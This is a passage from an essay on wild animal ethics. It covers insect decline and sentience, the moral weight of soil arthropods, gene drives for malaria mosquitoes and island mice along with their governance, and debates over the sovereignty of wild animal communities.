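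Crocker (2026) concludes in *Ecological dark matter* that decline is the main trend among land insects wherever scientists have monitored them carefully, but that scientists have barely monitored the tropics, where most insect species live. This evidence is enough to justify conservationists' alarm.

A sentientist needs data on young insects, because most insect suffering happens to them if the argument from reproduction is right, but Malaise traps catch flying adults. Fewer adults usually means fewer eggs, but each female may lay more when there is more food per insect, so the number of short lives could fall by much less than 76%. The studies also leave out most arthropods. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the world's soils contain about 10¹⁹ arthropods, give or take a factor of two. About 95% of them are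 mites and springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects. Nobody knows whether their numbers are rising or falling worldwide.

### Can insects suffer?

An insect that flinches from heat may feel nothing. Nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, can trigger a reflex without any experience of pain. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed eight criteria for judging whether an animal probably has more than reflexes:

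1. It has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals in its own body, change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward.
6. It tends or guards the place where it is injured.
7. It learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation.
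8. It seeks out painkillers when injured.

Researchers test the fifth criterion with experiments like the one Matilda Gibbons and colleagues ran on bumblebees in 2022. The bees avoided feeders heated to 55°C, but they tolerated the heat more often when the hot feeders held sweeter sugar water, which would not happen if the avoidance were a fixed reflex.

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, as did adult cockroaches and termites. The framework counts five as strong evidence. Adults of three other orders (bees, ants and wasps; butterflies and moths; grasshoppers and crickets) met three or four, as did some juveniles. Beetles met fewer. No order clearly failed any criterion, but this is mainly because nobody has done most of the tests, especially on juveniles.

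In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025), Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues explain that an animal can meet five criteria, which counts as "strong evidence" of sentience, without being more likely than not to be sentient. Unconscious people still meet several of the criteria, and rats that have lost much of their brain still protect their injuries. Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold as a guide to when people should take precautions. The United States extended its animal welfare law to some birds in 1970, when birds would have met only three criteria, and few people now think that was a mistake.

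By the same method, insects as a class would meet seven. That count combines wound-tending in one species with weighing of rewards in another, so there may be no single species that meets all seven. The comparison with birds is still a good argument for treating insects carefully in farms and laboratories, but it doesn't provide the probability of sentience needed to add up welfare.

Sceptics of insect pain have long pointed to how insects behave when badly hurt. Craig Eisemann and colleagues noted in 1984 that insects walk on crushed legs without limping, and that a locust may keep feeding while a mantis eats it. Rowe writes that their paper, cited hundreds of times, became the main evidence against insect pain. Newer experiments are less consistent with that view. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, published in 2026, describes ants with heightened sensitivity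 like that of people when an old injury makes a light touch hurt. The biologist Shelley Adamo worries that engineers could build a robot to pass most of the behavioural tests, and more experiments of this kind will not resolve that concern.

There is hardly any evidence on whether mites and springtails are sentient. There is some evidence against sentience in soil nematodes (microscopic roundworms). The best-studied species has only 302 neurons, and the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that it fails the second criterion.

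### How much would one insect count?

Moral weight is how much one animal's experience counts relative to that of a human or another animal. The research group Rethink Priorities estimates it by comparing an animal's *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst it can feel, with a human's. The group's middle estimates are about 0.07 for a honey bee, 0.013 for a black soldier fly and 0.002 for a silkworm, allowing for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The plausible range for the fly is zero to about 0.2.

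Even far smaller weights would make a difference. There are about 8 billion people and 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, or 1.25 billion arthropods for each person. If *w* is the weight of one arthropod, then arthropods together outweigh humanity when

10¹⁹ × *w* > 8 × 10⁹

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.8 billionths. Allowing for the twofold uncertainty in Rosenberg and colleagues' count moves this threshold to somewhere between 0.4 and 1.6 billionths. A silkworm's weight of 0.002 is more than two million times as high.

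Some people would prefer to base moral weight on the number of neurons. The table shows the result for the roughly 4.4 × 10²⁰ soil nematodes, if each has 302 neurons and a person has 86 billion.

| Weight rises with | One nematode, as a share of a person | All soil nematodes, compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the number of neurons | 1 in 17,000 | 3.3 million times as much |
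| The number of neurons | 1 in 285 million | About 190 times as much |
| The square of the number of neurons | 1 in 80 million billion | Less than a millionth as much |

Nobody has a good reason to favor any of these rows more than slightly, yet they differ by a factor of several trillion. Weighting by body mass instead would make land arthropods count about as much as people and their livestock combined, because Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the two groups have about the same total mass.

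### Good lives or bad?

A high total weight means that arthropods matter a great deal, but whether there should be more or fewer of them depends on whether their lives are good.

Boreal forest soil holds about 200,000 arthropods per square metre, or 2 billion per hectare. If turning a hectare into farmland halves that number, and each arthropod counts for a millionth of a person, the billion that disappear count for as much as 1,000 people. Another assumption is that a good arthropod life is exactly as good as a bad one is bad.

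| Chance that their lives are good | Expected effect of clearing the hectare | What follows if nothing else matters |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Like preventing 100 bad human lives | Clear forests and use more insecticide |
| 50% | None | No reason to do either |
| 55% | Like preventing 100 good human lives | Protect and replant forests, and use less insecticide |

The person's confidence that the animals live well changes by ten percentage points between the first row and the last, though nobody has measured how well they live. The tipping point also depends on how bad a bad life is relative to how good a good one is. If a bad life is three times as bad as a good one is good, she should favour clearing the forest unless she is more than 75% confident that the animals live well.

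Insecticides may also fail to reduce the number of small animals. In field trials in the 1950s, DDT killed the mites that preyed on springtails, and the springtails multiplied. Spraying a field to prevent suffering could therefore poison some small animals and leave more alive than before.

### Do soil animals decide everything?

Vasco Grilo, who compares the cost-effectiveness of charities, argues in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (2025) that most projects, including those meant to help people or farm animals, change how much land people use, and that the effects on soil animals are far larger than the intended ones. If a human has a weight of 1, he gives a springtail about 63 millionths, a mite 37 millionths and a nematode 7 millionths. With these weights, soil mites and springtails alone count for more than 50,000 times as much as humanity.

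His best guess is that their lives are bad. In *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, he infers that using more land is good because it reduces the number of these animals. He estimates that producing a kilogram of beef prevents about 1.4 billion years of soil animals' lives. This implies that a vegetarian who replaces beef with beans, which need much less land, may be making the world worse for animals.

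The obvious objection is that Grilo thinks it only slightly more likely than not that these animals have bad lives. He puts the probability at 55% for springtails and 59% for nematodes, so one good study of springtails could reverse the advice on beef. Grilo accepts that it is uncertain whether their lives are good or bad, and wants more research for that reason. His weights are also extrapolations. They are between 0.3% and 3% of Rethink Priorities' figure for silkworms, which is itself very uncertain, and no experiment on pain in mites supports them.

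Grilo has a strong reply to people who already use such weights. In *Debate*, he asks animal charities that rely on Rethink Priorities' figures to count soil animals or explain why they don't. A charity that helps farmed shrimp because there are so many of them cannot easily dismiss springtails, which are far more numerous. It can argue that the evidence for sentience is much better in shrimp, but then it has to say how much evidence is enough. According to an overview on the EA Forum, a website about doing the most good, leaving out mites and nematodes might not help, because Grilo thinks ants and termites alone could dominate the calculation.

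### The rebugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that adding up welfare leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends this to insects. If each insect can be even slightly happy, a large enough number of happy insects would be better than a human population of any given size, so a utilitarian with limited resources should apparently prefer the insects.

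A world with the greatest possible number of happy insects might need only one insect species and no forests. An ecocentrist would dislike this outcome as much as most other people would.

Sebo thinks utilitarians have practical reasons to look after people first, and he does not propose replacing them with insects. Utilitarians, he argues, know much more about what people need and can't help anyone else for long if they neglect themselves. These reasons would weaken as people learned more about insects. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that certain widely held ethical principles, together with recent animal science, imply that humans deserve radically lower priority. They add that some readers may find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

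One way to avoid the conclusion is to put a cap on how much insects can count in total. Suppose *n* insects together count for as much as

*C* × *n*/(*n* + *k*)

people, where *C* is a million and *k* is 10¹⁵. The first 10¹⁵ insects count for half a million people, and no number of insects can ever count for more than a million. Humanity is safe, but the cap has an ugly side effect. If 10¹⁹ insects are already suffering, another 10¹⁵ add only as much as a hundredth of a person. The extra insects suffer just as much as the first ones did, so it is hard to see why their suffering should count 50 million times less.

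A better limit compares individuals. On this view, a person's death is so much worse than anything that can happen to a springtail that harm to any number of springtails can't outweigh it. Many people already think that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But the limit only protects people when something serious is at stake for them. If a choice between a forest and a plantation would barely affect any person's life, the effects on soil animals could still determine which is better.

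People could also ignore very small chances of sentience, for example by treating anything below one in a thousand as zero. This would probably exclude bacteria and perhaps nematodes, but it would not exclude flies, given the evidence on them. The problem with a threshold is that a tiny change in an estimate can have a huge effect. If springtails' chance of sentience rose from just below one in a thousand to just above it, about 3 × 10¹⁸ more animals would count.

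A more moderate version gives extra weight to the risk of achieving nothing. If springtails feel nothing, every project to help them fails, however many springtails there are. Someone who dislikes that risk can reasonably spend most of their effort on people, foxes or deer, whose sentience is not in serious doubt.

Many sentientists would rather leave the question open and protect insects for what they do for others. Hallmann and colleagues cite estimates that 80% of wild plants depend on insects for pollination and 60% of birds rely on them for food. A conservationist could readily accept this policy. Grilo objects that adding a small, certain benefit to a huge, uncertain effect still leaves the total huge and uncertain. In the forest example, if the animals have a 49% chance of living well, clearing the hectare is worth as much as preventing 20 bad human lives, which could outweigh the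 forest's benefits to people and birds.

This objection is correct if the 49% is a meaningful estimate. But a person who can say only that the chance is between 20 and 80% doesn't know whether the expected effect on soil animals is good or bad. She has to decide on some other basis, and she can at least estimate the effects on birds and people.

Some changes would help insects whether their lives are good or bad. If two insecticides protect a crop equally well and harm the same species, farmers could use the one that kills faster.

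## Gene drives as a means of changing wild populations

A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population after people release only a few carriers. Farmers have to keep spraying insecticide, which kills insects that are already alive, whereas a gene drive would change the insects' descendants. Conservationists hope to use gene drives to remove introduced rodents from islands. Some advocates for wild animals hope to use them to give animals fewer young, less pain or fewer parasites. Nobody has yet released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

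### How a drive copies itself

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one at random. If a mouse carries a new gene on only one chromosome, about half of its young inherit it. The gene therefore stays about as common from one generation to the next, unless it helps or harms the animals that carry it.

Modern gene drives use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Engineers insert the instructions for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, along with a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to one particular sequence. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the drive then works like this:

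1. Cas9 cuts the chromosome that lacks the drive, at the place where the drive sits on the other chromosome.
2. The cell repairs the cut by using the other chromosome as a template.
3. The template contains the drive, so the repair copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, and so does nearly every egg or sperm.

In the ideal case, copying never fails, the drive does no harm and animals mate at random. An animal then lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it. If *c* is the share of animals that carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

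1 − (1 − *c*)²

The table starts with one carrier in every hundred animals.

| Generation | Carriers of an ordinary gene | Carriers of a gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | over 99.9% |

Ten generations take about a year for a tropical mosquito and a few years for mice, but 40 years for an animal that breeds at age four. Gene drives hardly spread in animals that mostly reproduce without mating, such as aphids.

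A suppression drive reduces the number of animals, usually by disrupting a gene that females need to be fertile. A modification drive is meant to change a trait without changing the number of animals. Either kind can be self-sustaining, meaning it keeps spreading after a single release, or self-limiting, meaning it dwindles unless people release more carriers.

*A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-limiting drive that makes every female carrier sterile, so only males can pass it on. In a stable population, a male has on average one son that survives to breed. Even perfect copying therefore only keeps the number of male carriers steady, and any copying failure or reduction in the males' fitness makes that number fall. Repeated releases still eliminated caged mosquito populations.

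### Malaria mosquitoes in cages

The most successful experiments use the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (2018), Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues put a drive into *doublesex*, a gene that helps determine whether a mosquito develops as male or female. The drive disrupts a part of the gene that only females use. Males develop normally, but females with two disrupted copies have partly male bodies, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Males passed the drive to about 96% of their offspring, and females to more than 99%.

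Kyrou and colleagues stocked each of two cages with 300 ordinary female mosquitoes, 150 ordinary males and 150 males that had one copy of the drive. They picked 650 eggs at random to start each new generation. In both cages, the share of carriers rose from 25% to about 69% in the first three generations. In one cage, every mosquito carried the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share of carriers stayed at 65 to 70% for several generations before reaching 100% in generation 11, and egg-laying stopped in generation 12. The drive spread more slowly than in the ideal case partly because females with one copy had only about half as many larvae as ordinary females.

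An earlier drive in a different fertility gene had failed. It spread as predicted for four generations but was disappearing from generation 8 onwards, according to a conference report, *Second WIN International Conference*. Cells sometimes repair a cut by joining the loose ends, which can add or delete a few letters of DNA so that Cas9 no longer recognises the site. If the gene still works, mosquitoes with the altered site keep breeding while carriers of the drive become sterile, so resistance spreads.

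*Doublesex* is a better target because almost any change at the cutting site seems to stop the gene from working in females. Among 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries, only one natural variant appeared at the site, and Cas9 could cut that too. Mutations appeared at the site in the cages, but none left a working gene. In 2021, *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* reported that the same drive also completely suppressed mosquitoes in large indoor cages within a year, without resistance.

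Kyrou and colleagues still decline to call their drive resistance-proof, because resistance too rare to appear in a small cage could arise in a large wild population. If one mosquito in ten million acquired a resistant gene that works, the two small cages, which held about 13,000 mosquitoes over the whole experiment, would almost certainly have contained no such mosquito. A wild population of a billion would have about 100 in every generation.

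Even without resistance, a gene drive that eliminates a caged population may only reduce a wild one. North, Burt and Godfray (2020), in *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive*, simulated a million square kilometres of West Africa. In the most favourable case, mosquito numbers settled about 95% lower four years after the first releases.

### Field plans in 2026

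Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, nearly all of them in Africa, so if gene drives work, delaying their use could lead to many more deaths. But no African country has released gene-drive mosquitoes, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, published in August 2026.

The research consortium Target Malaria spent years preparing for trials in Burkina Faso and Uganda. In August 2025 it released a small number of mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that were engineered to have mostly male offspring but carried no gene drive. Regulators and the local community had approved the release, but the national authorities then ordered the project to stop. In Uganda the consortium is still working with strains that have no gene drive and has no releases planned.

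Scientists at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College London have developed mosquitoes that could carry a modification drive. In a secure laboratory, the added genes hindered the development of local malaria parasites. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives in partnership with a University of California team.

These projects aim to protect people, but the first release would also give anyone who wants to use drives on wildlife the first evidence of how an engineered drive behaves outside a cage.

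### Mice on islands

House mice already have a natural gene drive, the *t* haplotype, a stretch of chromosome 17 that males with one copy pass to most of their young. In 2022 Luke Gierus, Aysegul Birand and colleagues put Cas9 and a guide molecule inside it. *Gene drive-mediated population elimination for biodiversity conservation* explains that, in their design, Cas9 disrupts the prolactin gene in the father's sperm-producing cells. Females need this gene to be fertile, so those that inherit two disrupted copies have no young. The team bred mice that passed on the haplotype and the disrupted gene often enough for eradication, according to its model. In the model, about 250 of these mice could clear an island of 200,000 mice in around 20 years.

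Other designs change the sex ratio. Prowse, Adikusuma and colleagues (2019), in *A Y-chromosome shredding gene drive for controlling pest vertebrate populations*, propose destroying the Y chromosome, so that animals that would have been male develop as fertile females and the population eventually runs out of males. Bunting, Godahewa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the potential of X chromosome shredding for mouse genetic biocontrol*, tried to destroy sperm that carry an X chromosome, so that fewer and fewer females would be born.

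Wild mice may be harder to change than these plans suggest. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, followed a population that carried the natural *t* haplotype. Of the 682 litters they tested, 47% had more than one father. Sperm from carriers competed poorly with sperm from other males. The haplotype became rarer over four and a half years, even though carriers pass it to far more than half of their young.

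If a drive did work, it would spare rodents the slow bleeding that poison causes, and no native birds would die from eating bait, but it would take much longer. On the imaginary island with 10,000 rats that each kill one chick a year, the rats would kill about 100,000 chicks during a steady decline over 20 years, whereas a successful poison drop would save nearly all of them. A bird species close to extinction might not survive that long.

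A drive could also spread beyond the island. Rats and mice reached most islands by boat, and an animal carrying the drive could get back to a continent the same way. Kevin Esvelt, an American biologist who helped to invent CRISPR gene drives, and the geneticist Neil Gemmell argued in 2017 that self-sustaining drives are too likely to spread for conservationists to use them. Esvelt has worked on a self-limiting alternative, the "daisy drive", which splits the drive into a chain of parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it dies out, then the second does, and eventually the whole drive stops.

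### Less pain, fewer parasites

Esvelt has also argued that people become responsible for suffering in nature once they can prevent it. His main example is screwworm, and Uruguayan researchers have begun to develop a suppression drive against it. Screwworm is the most feasible target for a drive meant to improve animal welfare, because the fly breeds quickly and engineers could adapt a design that already works in mosquitoes.

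Reducing pain is much harder. In 2016 David Pearce proposed using gene drives to spread genetic variants that make animals less sensitive to pain. His best-known candidate is *SCN9A*, a gene that nerve cells need to send pain signals. People with no working copy feel no pain, so they often injure themselves badly, and they have no sense of smell. A fox with the same condition would probably starve. Pearce wants to spread milder variants, which could be less harmful, but nobody has tested whether wild animals would survive with them.

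Many other genes affect pain, and many affect the number of young an animal has. A drive changes only one or a few places in the genome, so it is a poor tool for making small adjustments to dozens of genes. But single genes sometimes have large effects. Booroola sheep have a mutation that adds about one lamb to each litter, so it could be worth looking for a mutation that reduces litter size in another species.

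### Can a costly trait spread and last?

Having fewer young is exactly the kind of trait that natural selection removes. Let *d* be the share of a carrier's young that inherit the gene, and let *s* be the fraction of its young that the gene costs each carrier. While the gene is rare and the population is stable, the number of carriers multiplies in each generation by

2*d*(1 − *s*)

A carrier passes an ordinary gene to each offspring with probability *d* = one half, so the gene becomes rarer if it reduces the number of offspring carriers have. For a drive, *d* is close to 1, so the drive spreads unless it reduces that number by about half or more. If only females have fewer offspring, the average reduction across both sexes is half as large. A drive that halved the number of offspring each female carrier had would therefore still become nearly 1.5 times as common in each generation.

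So a gene drive can spread a trait that selection would otherwise remove, including one that harms the animals. Keeping the trait is harder, because once every chromosome has the drive, it has nothing left to copy itself onto, and ordinary selection takes over. Suppose one copy in a million has a mutation that switches the new trait off, and copies with this mutation leave 10% more descendants in each generation than the others. Half of all copies would have the mutation after about 145 generations, which is several decades for mice. Engineers could release an updated drive, but then the project would need permanent upkeep, like the barrier of sterile flies in Panama.

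### If a fish laid fewer eggs

The effect of Johannsen's plan to lower the fertility of species that have many offspring depends on why the young die. If they die because there are too many of them for the available food, a smaller brood leaves more food for each, and a larger share of them survives. If predators or storms kill a fixed share regardless of how many there are, a smaller brood produces fewer adults.

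Suppose a female fish lays a million eggs in her life, and 40 of her young would survive to breed in an uncrowded sea. Crowding reduces this to two. If survival falls with crowding in the same way as in the formula for the Dutch herds, fewer eggs would have these effects:

| Eggs per female | Adults, compared with before | Deaths of young, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
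| 500,000 | 77% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 23% | 2% |
| 50,000 or fewer | The population dies out | |

Ransom Myers and colleagues estimated in 1999 that when fish are scarce, each adult typically produces one to seven new adults a year. So 40 survivors per female, or 20 per parent, is reasonable for a fish that spawns over several years.

The second row looks attractive to a sentientist because early deaths fall by more than half and most of the adults remain. But even in the third row, nearly 100,000 young die for every two that survive. Reducing the number of eggs cannot by itself give fish a life history like that of lions, because the population dies out long before that point.

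The population in the third row is also precarious. Even without crowding, each female has only four surviving young, so a run of years in which survival falls by more than half would shrink the population no matter how scarce the fish became. Delon and Purves warn about this danger, which grows as the number of eggs falls.

Other species would respond too. After overfishing destroyed the cod stocks off Newfoundland, the shrimp and snow crabs that cod eat became far more numerous. Shrimp and crabs also have many young, so an advocate who made cod less fertile might prevent the deaths of billions of cod larvae but cause the deaths of even more shrimp larvae. To avoid this, she would have to change several species at once, or know enough about the food web to choose one whose decline wouldn't lead to growth in other species that have many young.

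### The rules so far

No treaty bans gene drives. In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main United Nations treaty on wildlife, rejected a temporary ban on releasing them. They agreed instead on wording vague enough for both supporters and sceptics to accept, according to a news report on Genetic Literacy Project. Under the convention, countries are now asked to take a precautionary approach and to consider releases only under specific criteria, including a scientific risk assessment in each case, measures to manage the risks and, where appropriate, the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. The United States has never joined the convention.

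In 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports such research, approved of the guidance's case-by-case approach, while critics cited in Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* called the final version "hollowed out". Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reports that delegates at preparatory talks in summer 2026 still disagreed about precaution and about how to watch for new technologies. That October in Yerevan, the parties adopted further decisions on risk assessment and on synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms and their genes, including gene drives), according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

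Conservationists are also divided. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), including governments, nonprofits and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on two motions in Abu Dhabi. One, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), would have called on members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread, including those with gene drives. It lost by one vote, according to *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) by GMWatch, which opposes the technology.

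The other motion, a policy on synthetic biology, passed with 88% of the vote, according to *Innovation Wins* by Revive & Restore, a nonprofit that promotes genetic tools for conservation. The policy neither supports nor opposes the technology, according to IUCN (2025). It calls for precaution, case-by-case decisions and the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities. It also covers uses outside conservation that could affect nature, so it would apply to a drive meant to improve animals' lives, though it does not bind governments.

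### Who may decide?

A government that approves a self-sustaining drive may be deciding for its neighbours too. Malaria Consortium's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies for malaria control in East Africa* warns that mosquitoes crossing borders could cause diplomatic trouble because the region has no common framework. Drives can also pass between animals that interbreed. Wolves mate with dogs, so a drive aimed at wolves could spread to pet dogs.

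The voting rule can block a gene drive that nearly every country wants or allow one that nearly every country opposes. Suppose a species lives in ten countries that decide independently. If all ten must agree and each is 90% likely to say yes, the chance of release is only 35%. If any country may act alone and each is only 10% likely to want to, the chance that at least one releases the drive is 65%.

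There is a good case for letting the people at risk of malaria decide whether to use a gene drive, since they would gain most if it worked and bear much of the harm if it went wrong. Think Global Health argues that African governments should authorise the trials and independent African-led groups should run them, because developers should not judge their own product. Esvelt took a similar approach in a project to make mice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard resistant to Lyme disease without a gene drive. He consulted the islands' residents before the engineering began.

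It is harder to say who should decide about a drive meant to help wild animals. The animals would gain or lose most, but nobody can ask them. People who live nearby may care more about hunting or fishing than about animal welfare or wild nature. An ecocentrist in another country may feel a loss if predators or their prey change everywhere, and a sentientist may feel the same if a local vote keeps a painful parasite in existence. Both have a reasonable claim to be heard, but giving each a veto would prevent almost any release.

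Mistakes would also be hard to undo. Engineers could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but Cas9 would probably remain in the population, and the second drive could fail or cause problems of its own. No drive could bring back a population that had died out.

This is a strong reason to begin with self-limiting drives in places that animals seldom leave. If the residents dislike the results, they can stop the releases, and the drive will dwindle. That would work for mice on a remote island, but probably not for cod, which live along the coasts of many countries and in waters that no country governs.

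## Sovereignty and capabilities as limits on intervention

Some defenders of animals would object to using a self-limiting gene drive on deer or foxes, even if engineers perfected it and every affected country approved it. They think wild animals have a claim to live their own lives, and that reducing suffering is not always enough reason to override that claim.

Regan held this view. In a passage that Reducing Suffering quotes, he writes that wildlife managers are "neither the accountants nor managers of felicity in nature", and that they should keep human hunters away and otherwise let animals be. He expected critics to object that this policy would not minimise suffering, and replied that minimising it cannot be the overarching goal for anyone who takes animals' rights seriously. Better methods of reducing suffering would therefore not change his advice.

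In his 2004 preface, Regan adds that wild animals can generally get by without people's help. This claim about their abilities is far more plausible for an adult elk than for a cod larva.

Regan calls wild animals "other nations", a phrase from the American naturalist Henry Beston. Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka turned this idea into a political theory in *Zoopolis* (2011).

### Wild animals as sovereign communities

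*Zoopolis* argues that every sentient animal has a right not to be killed or harmed for people's benefit. People's other duties to an animal depend on its relationship to human society. Dogs and cows are fellow citizens, entitled to health care and protection from predators. Pigeons and raccoons are "denizens", who may live among people without joining their society. Animals that live apart from people belong to sovereign communities with their own territory.

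Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, extend sovereignty to wild animals, even though wild animals have no governments. They treat sovereignty as a tool for protecting those who depend on a territory from conquest, colonisation and displacement. Animals often need this protection more than people do, because many can live in only one kind of place. A hogfish on the Belize barrier reef gains nothing from a right to roam the world if someone destroys the reef. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore give sovereignty jointly to all the animals of a region, such as a reef or a watershed, but they deny that the reef itself has any moral status.

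Under this theory, people may not build new roads, settlements or mines on wild animals' territory. They must stop polluting it, including by changing the climate, and compensate the animals for past harm. An ecocentrist would welcome nearly all of this but would have to give up most culls.

People may still help wild animals by running refuges for those injured by traffic, sending aid after natural disasters, or fighting a plague that threatens to wipe out an ecosystem. A hiker may also frighten a predator away from its prey. But people may not take over the animals' lives. Horta (2013) says in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* that Donaldson and Kymlicka would reject a plan to end starvation in a herd by supplying food and contraceptives, even if the plan did no harm.

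Donaldson and Kymlicka also make sovereignty conditional on competence. A community must be able to respond to the challenges it faces, and its members must be able to grow and flourish in it.

### Failed states

Horta objects that hardly any wild community meets this condition. A frog population may last for thousands of years even though nearly all its frogs die soon after hatching. The population is competent only in the sense that it persists, and Horta thinks the individual frogs are ultimately what matter. If a human state let nearly all of its children die, other countries would call it a failed state and consider stepping in. He concludes that most wild animals live in a permanent humanitarian catastrophe, which aid can't end if it only restores normal conditions.

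Horta also asks why dependence on people would be bad for wild animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka think rescued farm animals can live well in sanctuaries, where people look after them. If so, it is not obvious why a deer could not also live well while depending on people.

Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that a sanctuary gives a cow more freedom than she had on the farm but would give a deer less than it had in the wild. Stopping falcons from eating songbirds would require keeping them apart in cages. Wild animals in zoos often try to escape or attack their keepers even after years of captivity, so their resistance is more than a passing fear of strangers.

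Donaldson and Kymlicka also deny that a high death rate alone makes a state a failed one. Murder is almost 100 times as common in some Latin American and African countries as in some East Asian ones, but nobody thinks Japan has the right to take over Honduras to make its people safer. Hondurans have an interest in running their own country, which includes being free to make mistakes. A police state with a strict curfew might have fewer murders and still be a worse place to live.

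This comparison understates the problem. Honduras had about 90 murders per 100,000 people in its worst year. At that rate, about 6% of people would be murdered over 70 years. If a frog has 1,000 tadpoles and two survive, 99.8% of them die young. Unlike most Hondurans, a tadpole that dies in its first week doesn't live long enough to benefit from belonging to a self-governing community.

Donaldson and Kymlicka largely concede this. They accept that many animals in species that have many offspring have little chance of an autonomous, flourishing life. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka goes further, saying that such species live in something like a chronically failed state and that the principled argument for their sovereignty is weak. He still opposes large interventions on their behalf, because these might require further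 interventions. Fish, birds and mammals live on tadpoles, so if frogs had fewer young, people might have to feed those predators and then manage whatever the feeding disturbed.

So the frogs have to bear their losses partly for the sake of the herons. Horta rejects this trade, since animals with few offspring are a tiny minority and their independence seems a poor reason to abandon all the others. Donaldson and Kymlicka have a better argument against clearing the pond to prevent suffering, which is that even if a frog would have been better off never existing, it doesn't follow that killing it benefits it. But that argument only protects animals that are already alive, so it gives no reason to oppose contraceptives, which don't kill any animals.

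### Whose affairs are they?

A state's right to run its own affairs assumes that its members have affairs in common. Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, doubts that this is true of the animals of the African savannah, since a cheetah's competence lies in catching gazelles and a gazelle's in escaping. Cochrane also argues that hunted, sick and starving animals have no interest in keeping their community as it is. Animals may resist human help, but like people, they can be wrong about what is good for them.

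Cochrane bases rights on each animal's interests and abilities rather than on membership of a group, so a gazelle's right to life can sometimes include a right to protection from predators. It usually doesn't at present, because protection would burden people too much and would harm lions and scavengers. But he thinks people should save wild animals from a slow death if they could do it by adding a chemical to the animals' waterhole, without side effects.

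The philosopher Bernd Ladwig argued in 2015 that wild animals have a strong interest in their habitat but none in governing themselves, so rights to habitat would protect them as well as sovereignty would. But a right to habitat would keep loggers out of a forest while still allowing vets in to treat the animals. If Ladwig is right, people need some other reason to leave the animals in a protected forest alone.

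Hooley (2022) also thinks, in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, that sovereignty is a poor fit for wild animals. He compares their communities to protected states, which rely on a stronger state for defence. This comparison makes it clearer that governments have to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals.

Donaldson and Kymlicka have since revised their theory, partly in a 2025 book, *Animals and the Right to Politics*. In *Political Animals*, which summarises the book, they reject the charge that wild animal communities are failed states by pointing to how well many animals live together. In one group of olive baboons, tuberculosis killed the dominant males. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, and young males who joined from elsewhere learned the new ways. The change outlasted every baboon that had lived through the outbreak. This is good evidence that baboons have politics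 of a sort, but it is no evidence about frogs or cod, the animals on which Horta based his objection.

Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026), in *Scale Political*, distinguish communities that share a society from communities that share only a place. A wolf pack is a society with its own norms. Wolves, beavers and migrating waxwings in the hills between Ontario and New York share only a place, which needs protection from threats such as a planned high-speed railway. Predators and prey can share a place without being friends, so Cochrane's point about cheetahs and gazelles no longer shows that predators and prey have nothing in common to protect.

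But the distinction creates a new difficulty. If a herd of deer and a pack of wolves are separate societies, a hunt looks like an attack by one on the other, and outsiders may normally help a society under attack. Cochrane raised this worry in 2013, suggesting that protecting animal communities from one another might require a theory of just war. Donaldson and Kymlicka can reply that wolves have no other way to live. That excuses the wolves, but it doesn't explain why people who could feed them some other way should allow the hunt.

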